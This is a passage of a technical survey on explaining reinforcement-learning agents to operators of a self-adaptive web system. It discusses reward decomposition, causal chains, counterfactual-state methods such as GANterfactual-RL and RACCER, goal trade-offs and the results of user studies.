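The user study doesn't establish whether people make these mistakes. Participants completed 72% of the tasks about particular decisions correctly, the lowest rate of the three groups of tasks. In some of these tasks, they had to recognise on the dashboard which decisions the agent was uncertain about, so a correct answer may mean only that they found the flag.

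The flag also comes with a sentence built from a template. It names the outweighed goal and the action that would have served it, then the chosen action and the dominant goal. For the revenue flag in the worked example, it would read roughly, "For revenue, I should add a server, but it is more important now to do nothing for the sake of user satisfaction." This leaves out costs, even though the agent would have added the server if it had ignored them. The template has room for only one dominant goal, so the reason it gives is incomplete whenever two are needed to explain the choice. A version based on the minimal sufficient explanation would avoid this.

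The phrase "for revenue, I should" can also mislead. The revenue sub-agent's values are calculated assuming that the overall agent makes all later decisions, so they show only which single action, taken now, would bring the most revenue. An agent that maximized only revenue might act quite differently.

### How close the decision was

The gap between the two highest sums is a simpler answer to an operator who asks about certainty. In the worked example, that gap is 0.3, while the gap between the best and worst actions is 1.9. An explanation can convey this without numbers by saying that adding a server was a close second.

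The gap between two actions' values is not a reliable measure of how much the agent knows. A small gap may mean the agent has learned correctly that the actions are about equally good, in which case the operator can safely choose either. A network can also produce very different values in a situation the agent has never encountered.

*IxDRL* (2023), a later toolkit for analysing learned behaviour, measures differences in action-values separately from the agent's lack of experience. One measure is the gap between the best and worst action-values, which can point to an action that an operator may want to forbid in certain conditions. Another compares the predictions of several models of the environment. Where the predictions differ, the agent has probably had little experience. In SWIM, this measure could usefully warn operators during an unusual surge in traffic, even if one action appears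 much better than the others.

### Describing the expected consequences

A difference of 0.4 points means little to someone who runs a website. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, propose describing events instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn the question into an alternative policy. The method adds a bonus, Q_I, to the agent's own action-values, Q_t, for the actions the user asked about: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a).
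2. Simulate the agent's policy and the alternative for a number of steps, using a model that predicts the next state.
3. Translate the simulated states and outcomes into terms the user knows. A separate classifier recognises each one, such as "pages are slow".
4. Report the differences.

The first step allows questions about a course of action, such as "Why not add servers until pages load in half a second?", as well as about a single choice. The bonus fades as the simulation moves away from the present state, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the agent's normal behaviour. This roughly matches what happens when an operator overrides the agent for a while and then hands back control.

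For step 13, an answer might read: "If the agent does nothing, costs stay the same and optional content stays off. If it adds a server, costs rise now, and optional content can return in a few minutes." Van der Waa and colleagues describe two ways to choose which differences to include. The first includes only what is unique to the agent's own policy. Here, that would leave out the return of optional content, which is the best argument for overruling the agent. An operator who has to approve or reject the decision needs the second, which includes what is unique to either policy.

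Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot survey in which 82 people compared prepared explanations of an agent crossing a small grid with traps and a monster. Participants chose the explanation that helped them more, then said what guided their choice. They tended to prefer explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of its next action, and explanations with a lot of information to those with little. The researchers point out that the best next action was mostly obvious in such a simple task, so explaining it may have seemed trivial. The survey also measured what people liked rather than what they understood. Because of these limits, it is weak evidence against Miller's advice to select only a few causes.

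Arzate Cruz and Igarashi combine simulating consequences with comparing goals. For both the chosen action and the alternative, their tool simulates two seconds of the game and adds up the reward from each component. On a laptop, it answers a "why not" question in about 5 seconds and a "why" question in about 15. They report that 13 non-experts in reinforcement learning could use it to diagnose and correct the program's behaviour.

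The length of the simulation matters more in SWIM than in a fast video game. If a server takes 60 seconds to boot, a 30-second simulation would include its cost but none of its benefits, so doing nothing would always look better than adding the server. The answer is also only as accurate as the model that predicts the next state, and that model is likely to be least accurate for actions the agent seldom takes.

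### Tracing a causal chain

Forecasts list events but don't show how one leads to another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) connects each action to a goal through the variables in between. A developer first draws a graph of which variables affect which others and labels each arrow with the action that causes the effect. During training, regression models learn the size of each effect from stored experience.

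For SWIM, the chain for Add Server might run from active servers to utilisation, response time and user satisfaction. The explanation gives the start and end of the chain but leaves out utilisation: "The agent added a server to have more servers running, because the goal is shorter response times and satisfied users."

A "why not" answer compares the causal chains for two actions and reports the variables that differ. In an example from StarCraft II, someone asks why the agent built supply depots and not barracks. The answer is that the agent had one depot, and the desirable number in the causal model was three.

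Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched clips of the game and asked questions about them, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
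| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8, so watching the game without explanations taught people very little. The simple causal chains did significantly better than both no explanation and the list of variables. The more detailed version did not do significantly better than either. None of the explanations significantly affected trust.

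*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* objects that this method's learned equations describe the environment, not the agent's policy, so they explain why an action is a good idea but not why the agent chose it. In SWIM, an extra server does shorten response times, but the agent may have added one mainly because it expected to earn more from optional content later. The channel-by-channel comparison can distinguish these reasons, and the causal chain can explain how the server has its effect, so the two methods work best together.

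The same paper tries to account for the policy by training a small decision tree to imitate the agent. It then uses only the variables that appear in both the tree and the causal chain. In PolicyExplainer, Mishra and colleagues also use a decision tree as a stand-in for the agent, and give conditions on the state as reasons. For SWIM, such a reason might be that utilisation was below 70%. An advantage of using a tree is that it doesn't require action-values. But when the tree and the agent disagree, the explanation describes the tree rather than the agent. In the tests in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the tree predicted 97% of the agent's actions in StarCraft II but only 73% in a spacecraft-landing task.

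In a further study of 90 people in that paper, plain causal chains did not improve performance by a statistically significant amount in either a rescue task or a cooperative one. In the rescue task, participants predicted 71% of the agent's actions correctly with causal chains and 62% without any explanation. In the other task, which required them to cooperate with the agent, they chose the right action 50% of the time with causal chains and 46% without any explanation. When the explanations also named a later action that the present one made possible, the figure in the cooperative task rose to 81%. An operator who shares control with an agent may therefore benefit from hearing what the present action makes possible next.

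All these studies used games, and it is easy to outperform a group that receives no explanation. *CausalXRL* (2026) uses a harder comparison in its study of human experts. The control group could look back at earlier states of a strategy game, while the other group received causal models instead. Both groups had to pick the agent's plan from up to eight options. A similar study of adaptive systems could compare explanations with the logs and monitoring displays that operators already have.

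### When the agent's expectations are wrong

Action-values are the agent's estimates, and they can be wrong. Suppose a marketing campaign is about to double SWIM's traffic, and nothing in the state indicates this. Pages would then load slowly if the agent did nothing, and the true satisfaction value of doing nothing might be 5.0, not 6.0, making its true sum 4.0. If the value of adding a server stayed at 4.7, the agent would have made the wrong choice. The explanation that doing nothing was better for satisfaction and costs would still accurately describe how the agent decided, but it would be wrong as advice to the operator.

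An explanation should present the agent's predictions as expectations rather than facts. An operator who knows that a marketing campaign will increase traffic can more easily object to "The agent expects pages to stay fast without another server" than to "Another server is unnecessary." Agreement between the agent and a simulation based on the same past experience is weaker support than it appears, because the simulation may repeat the agent's mistake.

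An engineer can check some of these expectations afterwards by adding up the discounted rewards that each channel received and comparing the total with the logged action-value. When γ is 0.9, the first 44 or so steps carry 99% of the weight. A single mismatch may be due to chance, but if satisfaction repeatedly falls short of its predicted value after the agent chooses to do nothing, the agent's estimate for doing nothing is too high. Like a check of the model's predictions, this covers only the actions the agent took.

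## Answering what would have led to a different action

At step 13 of the SWIM episode, the agent left the system alone, with Add Server a close second. An operator may still want to know what would have changed the decision. One possible answer is "The agent would have added a server if traffic had been 15% higher." This describes a counterfactual state, one that resembles the real state but in which the agent acts differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as taking a state s and another action a′ and changing s as little as possible to find a state s′ in which the agent chooses a′.

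The simplest method is to change one measurement in steps and run the agent's network on each version. Saulières describes an interface that works much like this for a game, using preset changes such as moving the player. With invented values for SWIM, the result might be:

| Traffic | No Adaptation | Add Server | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 5.0 | 4.7 | No Adaptation |
| 10% higher | 4.6 | 4.5 | No Adaptation |
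| 20% higher | 4.0 | 4.2 | Add Server |

The last row is a counterfactual state. The middle row supports an "even if" answer: even if traffic had been 10% higher, the agent would have done nothing. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) presents methods for finding such answers, which show an operator how much conditions can change before the agent's choice changes.

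The weakness of this method is that measurements seldom change alone. If SWIM received 20% more requests, its utilisation and response time would rise too. A tool that raises only the arrival rate gives the agent a state that the system may never produce, and the network's values for such a state may be unreliable.

### Changing the situation or changing the action

"What if?" can also mean "What would have happened if the agent had done something else?" *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) addresses this question with COViz, a tool that makes the agent take its second-best action, lets it follow its normal policy for a few more steps, and shows the result beside what the agent really did. In two user studies with a simulated driving agent, participants understood the agent's preferences better when they saw these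 outcomes together with the action-values for each reward channel than when they saw either alone.

COViz keeps the situation fixed and shows the consequences of different actions, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to overrule the agent. An operator who wants to know when the agent will add a server needs a counterfactual state, which shows how the situation would have to change for the agent to act differently.

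Researchers use the word "counterfactual" both for situations in which the agent would have acted differently and for what would have happened if it had. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative sequences of actions with better outcomes, and Kim and colleagues simulate whole alternative policies written by a language model. Gajcin and colleagues introduce their EARL library with a robot that turned left because it would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight. That example is about consequences, but EARL's methods search for states in which the agent would choose differently.

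### GANterfactual-RL

GANterfactual-RL treats the problem as a kind of translation. Image software can turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the field behind it alone. Similarly, this method turns a state in which the agent does nothing into one in which it would add a server. It works as follows:

1. Run the trained agent and sort the states by the action it chose. Huber and colleagues made 20% of the actions random to reach more varied states, but left the states with random actions out of the data. They also removed duplicates and balanced the number of states per action.
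2. Train two networks against each other. The generator receives a state and a target action, and produces an altered state. The discriminator learns to tell real states from generated ones and to predict which action the agent would take in each.
3. Reward the generator for states that look real and that the discriminator assigns to the target action. To discourage needless changes, also have it translate each state back, and penalise any difference from the original.

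The method needs no access to the agent's internal workings. However, the generator is trained to match the discriminator's predictions about the agent, which can be wrong. In tests on the video games Pacman and Space Invaders, only 46% to 70% of the generated states made the agent choose the target action, compared with 17% to 28% for the only earlier method for such agents. A tool should therefore run each generated state through the real agent and discard those that don't lead to the target action. This check takes almost no time.

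### RACCER

A state can look similar to the current one and still be hard or impossible to reach. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a chess position that closely resembles the current one but that no sequence of legal moves can produce from it. In SWIM, a state with three more servers differs from the current one only in its server count, but reaching it takes three actions plus the servers' boot time.

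The same two researchers built RACCER to search for sequences of actions instead of altered states. For a starting state x and a sequence of actions A, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, define three costs:

- Reachability is the number of actions in A, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself. If an agent prefers a blue key to a red one, an explanation that starts with the red key says little about how this agent behaves.
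- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent will choose the target action after the sequence, given everything else that may happen in the meantime.

The total loss is a weighted sum, L = αR + βF + γS. RACCER builds a tree rooted at the current state. It picks a promising or little-explored state in the tree, tries every action from it, and scores the results in a simulator, repeating these steps 300 times. It keeps only the states in which the agent chooses the target action, then returns the one with the lowest loss. The signs in the published formulas and weights are inconsistent, so anyone who reimplements the method should check that short, likely and reliable sequences score best.

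The fidelity formula also needs care because its result depends on the scale of the rewards. It converts action-values into probabilities with softmax, which assigns higher probabilities to higher values. For SWIM values of 5.0, 4.7 and 3.1, the probabilities are 53%, 39% and 8%, although a trained agent would take the first action nearly every time. If all rewards were ten times larger, the agent would behave exactly as before, but the probabilities would become 95%, 5% and almost zero. An engineer may have to rescale the values to get a meaningful result.

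RACCER did better than GANterfactual-RL in two small grid worlds when coverage and validity are considered together. Coverage is the share of requests for which a method returns any answer, and validity is the share of those answers that produce the target action.

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER |
|---|---|---|
| First grid world: coverage | 100% | 75% |
| First grid world: validity | 58% | 100% |
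| Second grid world: coverage | 100% | 81% |
| Second grid world: validity | 46% | 100% |

RACCER gave a working answer to 75% of requests in the first world and 81% in the second, compared with 58% and 46%. Most of its failures were requests for an action that a well-trained agent would never take, such as walking away from its target. In the second world, only five of 400 requests failed for any other reason. The paper reports this as 0.0125%, but five of 400 is 1.25%.

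Partly trained agents are harder to explain, which matters for systems that learn while running. Gajcin and Dusparic repeated the test with agents that had received a tenth of the training. In the second world, RACCER's coverage fell to 44% and GANterfactual-RL's validity fell to 20%.

### Asking about the future or the past

Psychologists distinguish between "If you earn more, the bank will approve your next loan" and "If you had earned more, the bank would have approved your loan." For a classifier, which has no notion of time, the two come to the same thing. An agent's states follow one another, so they require different searches. The original RACCER looks only forward, and two later variants divide the work:

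- RACCER-Advance starts from the present state and tries different future actions.
- RACCER-Rewind goes back several steps and tries different actions from there.

Both replace the search tree with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with a set of action sequences, combines and alters them over many generations, and keeps those that no other sequence beats on all three objectives.

In SWIM, the forward search might find "If someone turns the dimmer up twice, the agent will add a server." The backward search might find "If the agent had not removed a server two steps earlier, it would have turned optional content back on at this step." Both answers are about actions, but operators are at least as likely to ask about traffic, which no action in SWIM controls. If the simulator replays the recorded traffic, both searches will find only states with that traffic.

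To answer the question about traffic, an engineer can replay the episode with the traffic scaled up by 5%, then 10% and so on, keeping the agent's earlier actions fixed, until its choice at step 13 changes. Utilisation and response time then rise with the requests, so the simulator can produce the resulting state.

### The bike-sharing test

In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues published a test of GANterfactual-RL and all three RACCER variants on an adaptive system. They used EARL to explain an agent that moves bikes between stations in a simulation modelled on New York's bike-sharing scheme. It has five stations. Two receive more bikes than they rent out, two often run short, and one is balanced. The state has 38 features, including the number of bikes at each station, the weather and the type of day. The agent chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to, and how many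 to move, up to ten. Its reward is

R = −100 · (bike shortage) − 0.01 · n

where n is the number of bikes moved. One missing bike therefore costs as much as moving 10,000.

The researchers chose 100 of the 306 states the agent encountered, favouring those with a large difference between the best and worst action. All four methods returned an explanation for 99% of them. They differed more in the following respects:

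| Method | Training beforehand | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | about 14 hours | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
| RACCER (tree search) | none | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | none | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | none | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

A few of the published figures are misprinted or don't match the text. The time for GANterfactual-RL is printed as "0.0.00073" seconds, and 0.00073 fits the text, which puts it under a millisecond. The results table lists 5 · 10⁴ seconds (13.9 hours) of training, but the text gives about 16 hours. According to the text, RACCER's states are slightly closer to the original than the other methods', but its closeness score in the table is the lowest, at 0.5567 compared with 0.5671 for GANterfactual-RL. The four scores are so similar that the discrepancy makes no practical difference.

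The 99% coverage is less impressive because the researchers accepted any change of action instead of asking for a particular one. The agent chooses from 250 combinations of five sources, five destinations and ten quantities, so a state in which it moves six bikes instead of seven would qualify. Someone who asked why the agent didn't send bikes to another station would learn nothing from such a state.

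They also report no separate score for validity, which matters because a method can return answers that wouldn't change the decision. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) compares counterfactual methods for classifiers. On a wine-quality dataset, one method returned an answer to every request, but only 73% of those answers changed the classifier's output.

The RACCER variants score perfectly on plausibility because they consider only states that the simulator can reach. *PACE* (2026) reports the same effect for another method. Once every method searched the same set of feasible states, all of them scored 100%, even random search. GANterfactual-RL's score of 82% may overstate its plausibility, because the test checked only three rules, all of which compared a station's figures with its capacity.

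Plausible answers can still be hard to read because they include many changes. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features (31%), and RACCER-Advance changed about 22. Time passes while the agent acts, so many measurements change whether or not they affect the decision. A tool could reset the changed features to their original values one at a time and leave out of the answer those that don't affect the agent's choice, though some of the states it tested might be impossible.

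### During an incident and afterwards

An operator in a live incident usually wants to know what will happen next, so the forward search is a good fit. RACCER-Advance takes 35 seconds in the bike simulation, which may be acceptable before a server removal, but only if the removal can wait a minute. GANterfactual-RL is fast enough for any decision, but someone must train it in advance and the tool must filter out impossible states. For a question about a single measurement, the stepwise method at the start of this section may be enough.

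RACCER-Rewind is the better choice for a review the next day because it looks for the earlier actions that mattered. Explaining 100 decisions would take about two hours, so the job can run overnight. If an engineer wants the shortest list of changes and can wait three minutes, the slower original tree search is better.

Training GANterfactual-RL saves time only if it will be used to generate many explanations. Training takes 14 hours, in which RACCER-Advance could produce about 1,400 explanations. If the agent keeps learning, the generator may need retraining as the policy changes, which takes more time. The RACCER variants query the agent directly, so they have no generator to retrain, but they need a resettable simulator. All these times come from one simulation and will differ for other systems.

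### What people learn from counterfactual states

Gajcin and colleagues did not test their explanations on people, but Gajcin and Dusparic did in the earlier RACCER paper. They used a grid world in which an agent must shoot a dragon and can walk around obstacles or chop them down. They recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed attention checks, of whom 58 saw explanations from GANterfactual-RL and 63 saw explanations from RACCER. For each of two agents, participants studied ten states with two counterfactual states each, then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without help.

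| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70.94% | 76.19% |
| Correct choice between the agents | 58.62% | 53.17% |

The difference in predictions was statistically significant (p = 0.0185). In the second task, participants had to choose the agent that would keep costs low, then the one that would finish quickly. RACCER gave them no advantage in this task, where random guessing would have been right half the time. Participants rated its explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not significantly more trustworthy.

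The study had no group without explanations, so it shows that RACCER's explanations were better than GANterfactual-RL's, but not that either helped. Huber and colleagues included such a group in their own study, in which 81 participants watched three Pacman agents and had to identify each one's main goal. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's counterfactual states scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, against 0.80 for those who saw none. But the people who saw them were no better at choosing an agent for a given purpose, and no more satisfied.

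*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches an agent's past for the smallest change of actions that would have prevented a bad outcome, such as a car crash. In a study using a simulated motorway, 60 people in two groups each saw ten example crashes with explanations. One group learned which earlier action to change and what to do instead, while the other learned only which action to change. In nine further crashes without explanations, the two groups found the decisive action about equally often (42.6% and 42.2%) and corrected it about equally often (17.0% and 18.5%). The group with the fuller explanations nevertheless felt significantly more confident. An operator with unfounded confidence may overrule an agent that was right, so a team should measure what people can do with an explanation as well as whether they like it.

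### Changes nobody can make, and too many answers

The *ACTER* paper also gives an example of a true but useless answer. After a car crashes, two counterfactual states show that it would have been safe in the lane to its left or to its right, but another vehicle was blocking the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. For SWIM, "The agent would have kept the optional content if traffic had been lower" is just as useless to an operator who wants the content back, though it can help an engineer understand the policy. A tool should therefore mark which changes a person or the agent could make and which depend on outside events.

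Several answers are often equally good. The agent might have added a server if traffic had been 15% higher, if the dimmer value had been higher, or if there had been one fewer server. Which change counts as the smallest depends on how the tool's developer chose to weigh ten requests per second against one server. ACTER returned an average of 2.4 alternatives for each crash, while every method in the bike-sharing test returned one. A reader who sees only one answer may take it for the only cause. Showing two or three answers that involve different measurements, or letting the reader pick the measurement, reduces this risk.

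### Explanations of a policy that has since changed

A counterfactual state can go out of date as the agent keeps learning. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) measured how quickly counterfactual explanations become invalid for classifiers that learn from changing streams of artificial data. They generated explanations at the start and checked them after 2,000 more examples. On the stream where the change did the most damage, only 29% or 35% were still valid, depending on the classifier, while on the mildest stream nearly all were. Adjusting the old explanations regularly kept almost all of them valid.

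Whether an explanation stays valid also depends on how the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested explanations designed to stay valid after small shifts in a network's weights. On one medical dataset, 94% did, but only 11% stayed valid after retraining from a new random start. The explanations most likely to stay valid also described larger changes to the original situation, so a lasting answer may be less precise. Neither study involved reinforcement learning, and an online agent's policy may change faster or more slowly than the models they tested.

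An old explanation can still be used to review a past decision, but it may not predict what the agent will do now. "Last night, the agent would have added a server if traffic had been 15% higher" remains true of last night's network, and a review should use the copy saved at that time. "The agent will add a server if traffic rises by 15%" is a prediction about the current network, so the tool should run the counterfactual state through the live agent again before showing the explanation to an operator. If the action no longer matches, the tool should search for a new counterfactual.

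## Answering which goal the agent is pursuing

A site owner who sees SWIM's agent turn off optional content may ask what the agent is trying to achieve. The owner could mean any of three things:

- What counts as success? For user satisfaction, SWIM's reward function counts only the average response time.
- How much does each goal weigh? The weights are 4 for user satisfaction, 2 for revenue and 1 for costs.
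- Which goal decided this particular action?

An engineer can read the formulas and weights in the code, and they stay the same until someone edits them. The goal that decides the agent's action can change at every step, and identifying it requires the action-values for each reward channel.

### Why the heaviest weight may not decide

A goal decides an action if the agent would have acted differently without it. At step 13 of the SWIM episode, the costs goal decided the action, even though it has the lowest weight. An action can also have two deciding goals, or none. If satisfaction and costs each favour an action strongly enough that the agent would choose it for either one alone, removing one of them doesn't change the action. Neither goal then decides it, and naming just one as the reason would be misleading.

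The same weight can also decide in one situation and not in another. Suppose that turning off optional content always saves half a second and costs 1 point of weighted revenue per step (invented values). SWIM's satisfaction formula then gives these results, ignoring the penalty for making a change:

| Response time with optional content | Without it | Gain in weighted satisfaction | Better choice |
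|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | 0.3 s | 4 · 0.5 / 0.98 = 2.04 | Turn it off |
| 3.0 s | 2.5 s | 4 · 0.5 / 20 = 0.10 | Keep it on |

The agent's choice depends mostly on satisfaction when pages are fairly fast, and on revenue when they are very slow. An owner who gave satisfaction the heaviest weight to protect users from long waits would therefore get the opposite of what they intended. Making the satisfaction formula steeper for long waits would be better than raising the weight. The weight would have to exceed 40 to change the choice in the second row, and satisfaction would then far outweigh the other goals whenever pages took less than a second.

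### Changing an unwanted trade-off

Metzger and colleagues describe three reasonable responses to the rise in traffic in the SWIM episode. The agent could add servers, which protects satisfaction and revenue but raises costs; lower the dimmer, which protects satisfaction without raising costs but gives up revenue; or do nothing and let satisfaction fall. The agent lowered the dimmer. Engineers who disagree with that choice can change the reward to favour adding servers.

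Before editing anything, an engineer should find out which part of the reward is at fault:

1. Collect the logged decisions that show the unwanted trade-off, and find the deciding goal for each.
2. Check whether that goal's formula describes what the owner wants. If it doesn't, correct the formula. If it does but the goal counts for too much, change the weight. If both are right, compare the agent's predicted rewards with the ones it received, because it may simply have learned the wrong values.
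3. Retrain a copy of the agent in the simulator on the same traffic. Compare response times, optional content and server costs rather than total reward, since totals from two different reward functions are not comparable.
4. Look for decisions that changed although nobody wanted them to.

Some owners want a strict ranking of goals, as in SWIM's original utility function, instead of a trade-off. An engineer can move the reward closer to that ranking by rewarding savings only when the dimmer is at 1. The costs channel would then depend on the dimmer as well as the servers, so its explanations would be harder to read.

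### How weights turn into plans

Research on planners offers another way to explain trade-offs. A planner calculates a course of action from a model of the system, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns one from experience, but both often maximize a weighted sum of goals. Wohlrab, Cámara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining quality attribute tradeoffs in automated planning for self-adaptive systems*, use the example of a robot that must cross a building quickly, without collisions and without disturbing people. It has two routes:

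| Route | Travel time | Collisions | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through private and semi-private rooms | 3.414 | 1 | 3 |
| Around them | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The planner converts each cost to a score between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the worst possible value. The shorter route scores 0.147 for time, 0.5 for collisions and 0 for intrusiveness, and the longer one scores 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights, the robot takes the longer route, by 0.333 to 0.215, although it is worse on two of the three goals. If only time and intrusiveness mattered, time would need nearly seven times the weight of intrusiveness before the robot took the shorter route. Someone who gave time a weight of 3 and intrusiveness a weight of 1 to put speed first would still get the longer route.

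A realistic system has far too many possible plans to compare by hand, so Wohlrab and colleagues run the planner many times with different weights and use machine learning to summarise the results. Their method groups similar plans, finds which goals vary together, and builds a decision tree that shows which choices separate one kind of plan from another. They demonstrate it on two systems and discuss how to prepare data for 24 others. In *Focusing on What Matters*, Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues report using the same kind of simplification in robot planning, software architecture and smart manufacturing.

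*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a tool that explains one plan at a time. For each goal, the tool looks for an alternative plan that does noticeably better on that goal while giving up as little as possible on the others. It then fills in a template stating what the alternative would improve, what it would worsen, and that the planner rejected it because the improvement was not worth the loss. For example, a robot might reject a route that is five minutes shorter because it raises the expected number of collisions by 0.4. If no plan could do better on a goal, the explanation states that instead.

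The explanations use units that people recognise, giving time in minutes and collisions as a count. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the tool reports that the robot will be "somewhat intrusive" at two locations rather than giving a score. An explanation for SWIM could replace a satisfaction score of 0.3 with the response time behind it: "Two more servers would make pages 0.3 seconds faster but raise server costs by 25%. Under the agent's reward function, the savings are worth more than the extra speed."

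Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people notice when a planner's priorities differ from their own. Each participant received a list of priorities in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel time, and judged whether three proposed routes were the best available. Half of the routes came from a planner with different priorities. Not counting seven people excluded for invalid answers, 49 participants saw only the proposed route and its costs, and 50 also saw one to three alternatives with explanations.

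The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times higher with explanations. Odds are not probabilities, but the published model implies the following chances of success for a typical participant and question:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Planner shares the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Planner has different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people therefore missed a misaligned plan more often than they caught it, and they were no less confident about those judgements. The explanations gave the costs of the alternatives, so participants could price and compare them. This makes the improvement unsurprising, but an owner needs those figures to decide whether to accept a trade-off.

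Applying this to a learning agent takes more work because engineers would have to train a separate agent for each set of weights, whereas a planner can calculate an alternative on request. Training is slow, so it should happen in the simulator. Engineers could keep a few agents with different priorities for comparison, but they would have to retrain them when the live system changed.

### When each goal is expected to pay off

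Weights also leave out how the agent values time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate this with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to a treasure worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the drone expects these discounted rewards:

| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Sum |
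|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

Both routes earn 4 points, and the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner. Someone who saw only the sums might conclude that the drone values coins more than treasure. In SWIM, if a server takes three steps to boot and γ is 0.9, the benefits of adding it count for 0.9³, or 73%, of what they would without the delay. The agent therefore has a built-in preference for the dimmer, which none of the weights show.

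To get the separate figures, Towers and colleagues change the network so that it outputs a list of expected rewards for each action instead of one number. The last entry in the list covers everything beyond the chosen horizon, and the entries add up to the ordinary action-value. After each step, training moves the first entry toward the reward received. It moves each later entry toward the entry before it in the next state's list, since a reward three steps away now will be two steps away then. They retrained existing agents for three Atari games this way. This had little effect on scores, and training ran about 10% slower.

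Combining the split over time with reward channels can reveal a reason that neither shows alone. The table below splits the differences from the earlier worked example over time. In that example, the agent preferred doing nothing to adding a server by 0.3. The split over time is invented, and it assumes that the weights multiply the penalty of 0.1 for each change.

| Add Server compared with No Adaptation | This step | All later steps | Total |
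|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | −0.4 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Revenue | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Costs | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Sum | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

Adding a server is at a disadvantage only because of the penalty in the first step. In later steps, the server has a net benefit. An engineer who wanted more servers should reduce the penalty before changing the weights.

Expected rewards can still be hard to interpret. In a game where each reward is either 0 or 1, an expected reward of 0.4 means a 40% chance of scoring. In SWIM, the same value could mean a guaranteed reward of 0.4 or a chance of either a much higher or a much lower one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* avoids this ambiguity by predicting the probability of named events at each future step. Its example is a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger without running out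 of fuel, and that sometimes gets stuck in traffic.

With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably collect the passenger after four or five steps and deliver them after nine or ten. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first, and the pickup comes no earlier than step 18. The two forecasts show that the learned strategy changes between 9 and 10 units, and that a taxi with 10 units still has some risk of running out around step 10. An engineer who finds that risk too high could increase the penalty for running out, so that the taxi refuels earlier. For SWIM, the forecast events might be "pages take longer than one second" and "optional content is on".

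The paper compares its predictions with exact values, which the researchers could calculate because the world was small. The average errors were tiny, but for actions the taxi would not have chosen, the predicted probability of running out of fuel was off by as much as 0.34 in a typical training run. An operator considering an override would depend on predictions about such actions, yet the paper concludes that the explanations are reliable.

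### Stating the chance of success

People who have never heard of action-values may prefer a single probability. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, replace an explanation such as "I went left because the Q-value is −0.181" with "I went left because that has a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal." They estimate the probability in three ways:

- By counting: divide the number of times an action was part of a successful run by the number of times the robot took it. This needs a record of every step, which soon becomes too large.
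- By learning: train a second set of values alongside the action-values, using a signal of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no discount.
- By converting the action-value Q(s, a) directly, where R is the total reward for finishing the task: P ≈ ½ · log₁₀(Q(s, a) / R) + 1, with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits.

In a simulated building with six rooms, the three methods gave similar results, and the conversion came closest to the counts. The conversion needs no extra memory or training, but its estimated chance of success falls with distance to the goal as well as with risk. Suppose a robot is certain to reach a goal worth 1 point, with the reward discounted ten times at a γ of 0.9. Its action-value is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and the formula converts this to a 77% chance of success.

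Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, asked people to rate the usefulness of both kinds of explanation from 0 to 10, and analysed answers from 183 of them. The 84 with little knowledge of machine learning rated explanations based on action-values 1.94 on average and those based on probabilities 7.56. The 22 who considered themselves experts rated them 7.33 and 8.36. Non-experts also slightly preferred explanations that compared two actions. However, a bare action-value is a weak baseline, and participants only rated the explanations without having to use them.

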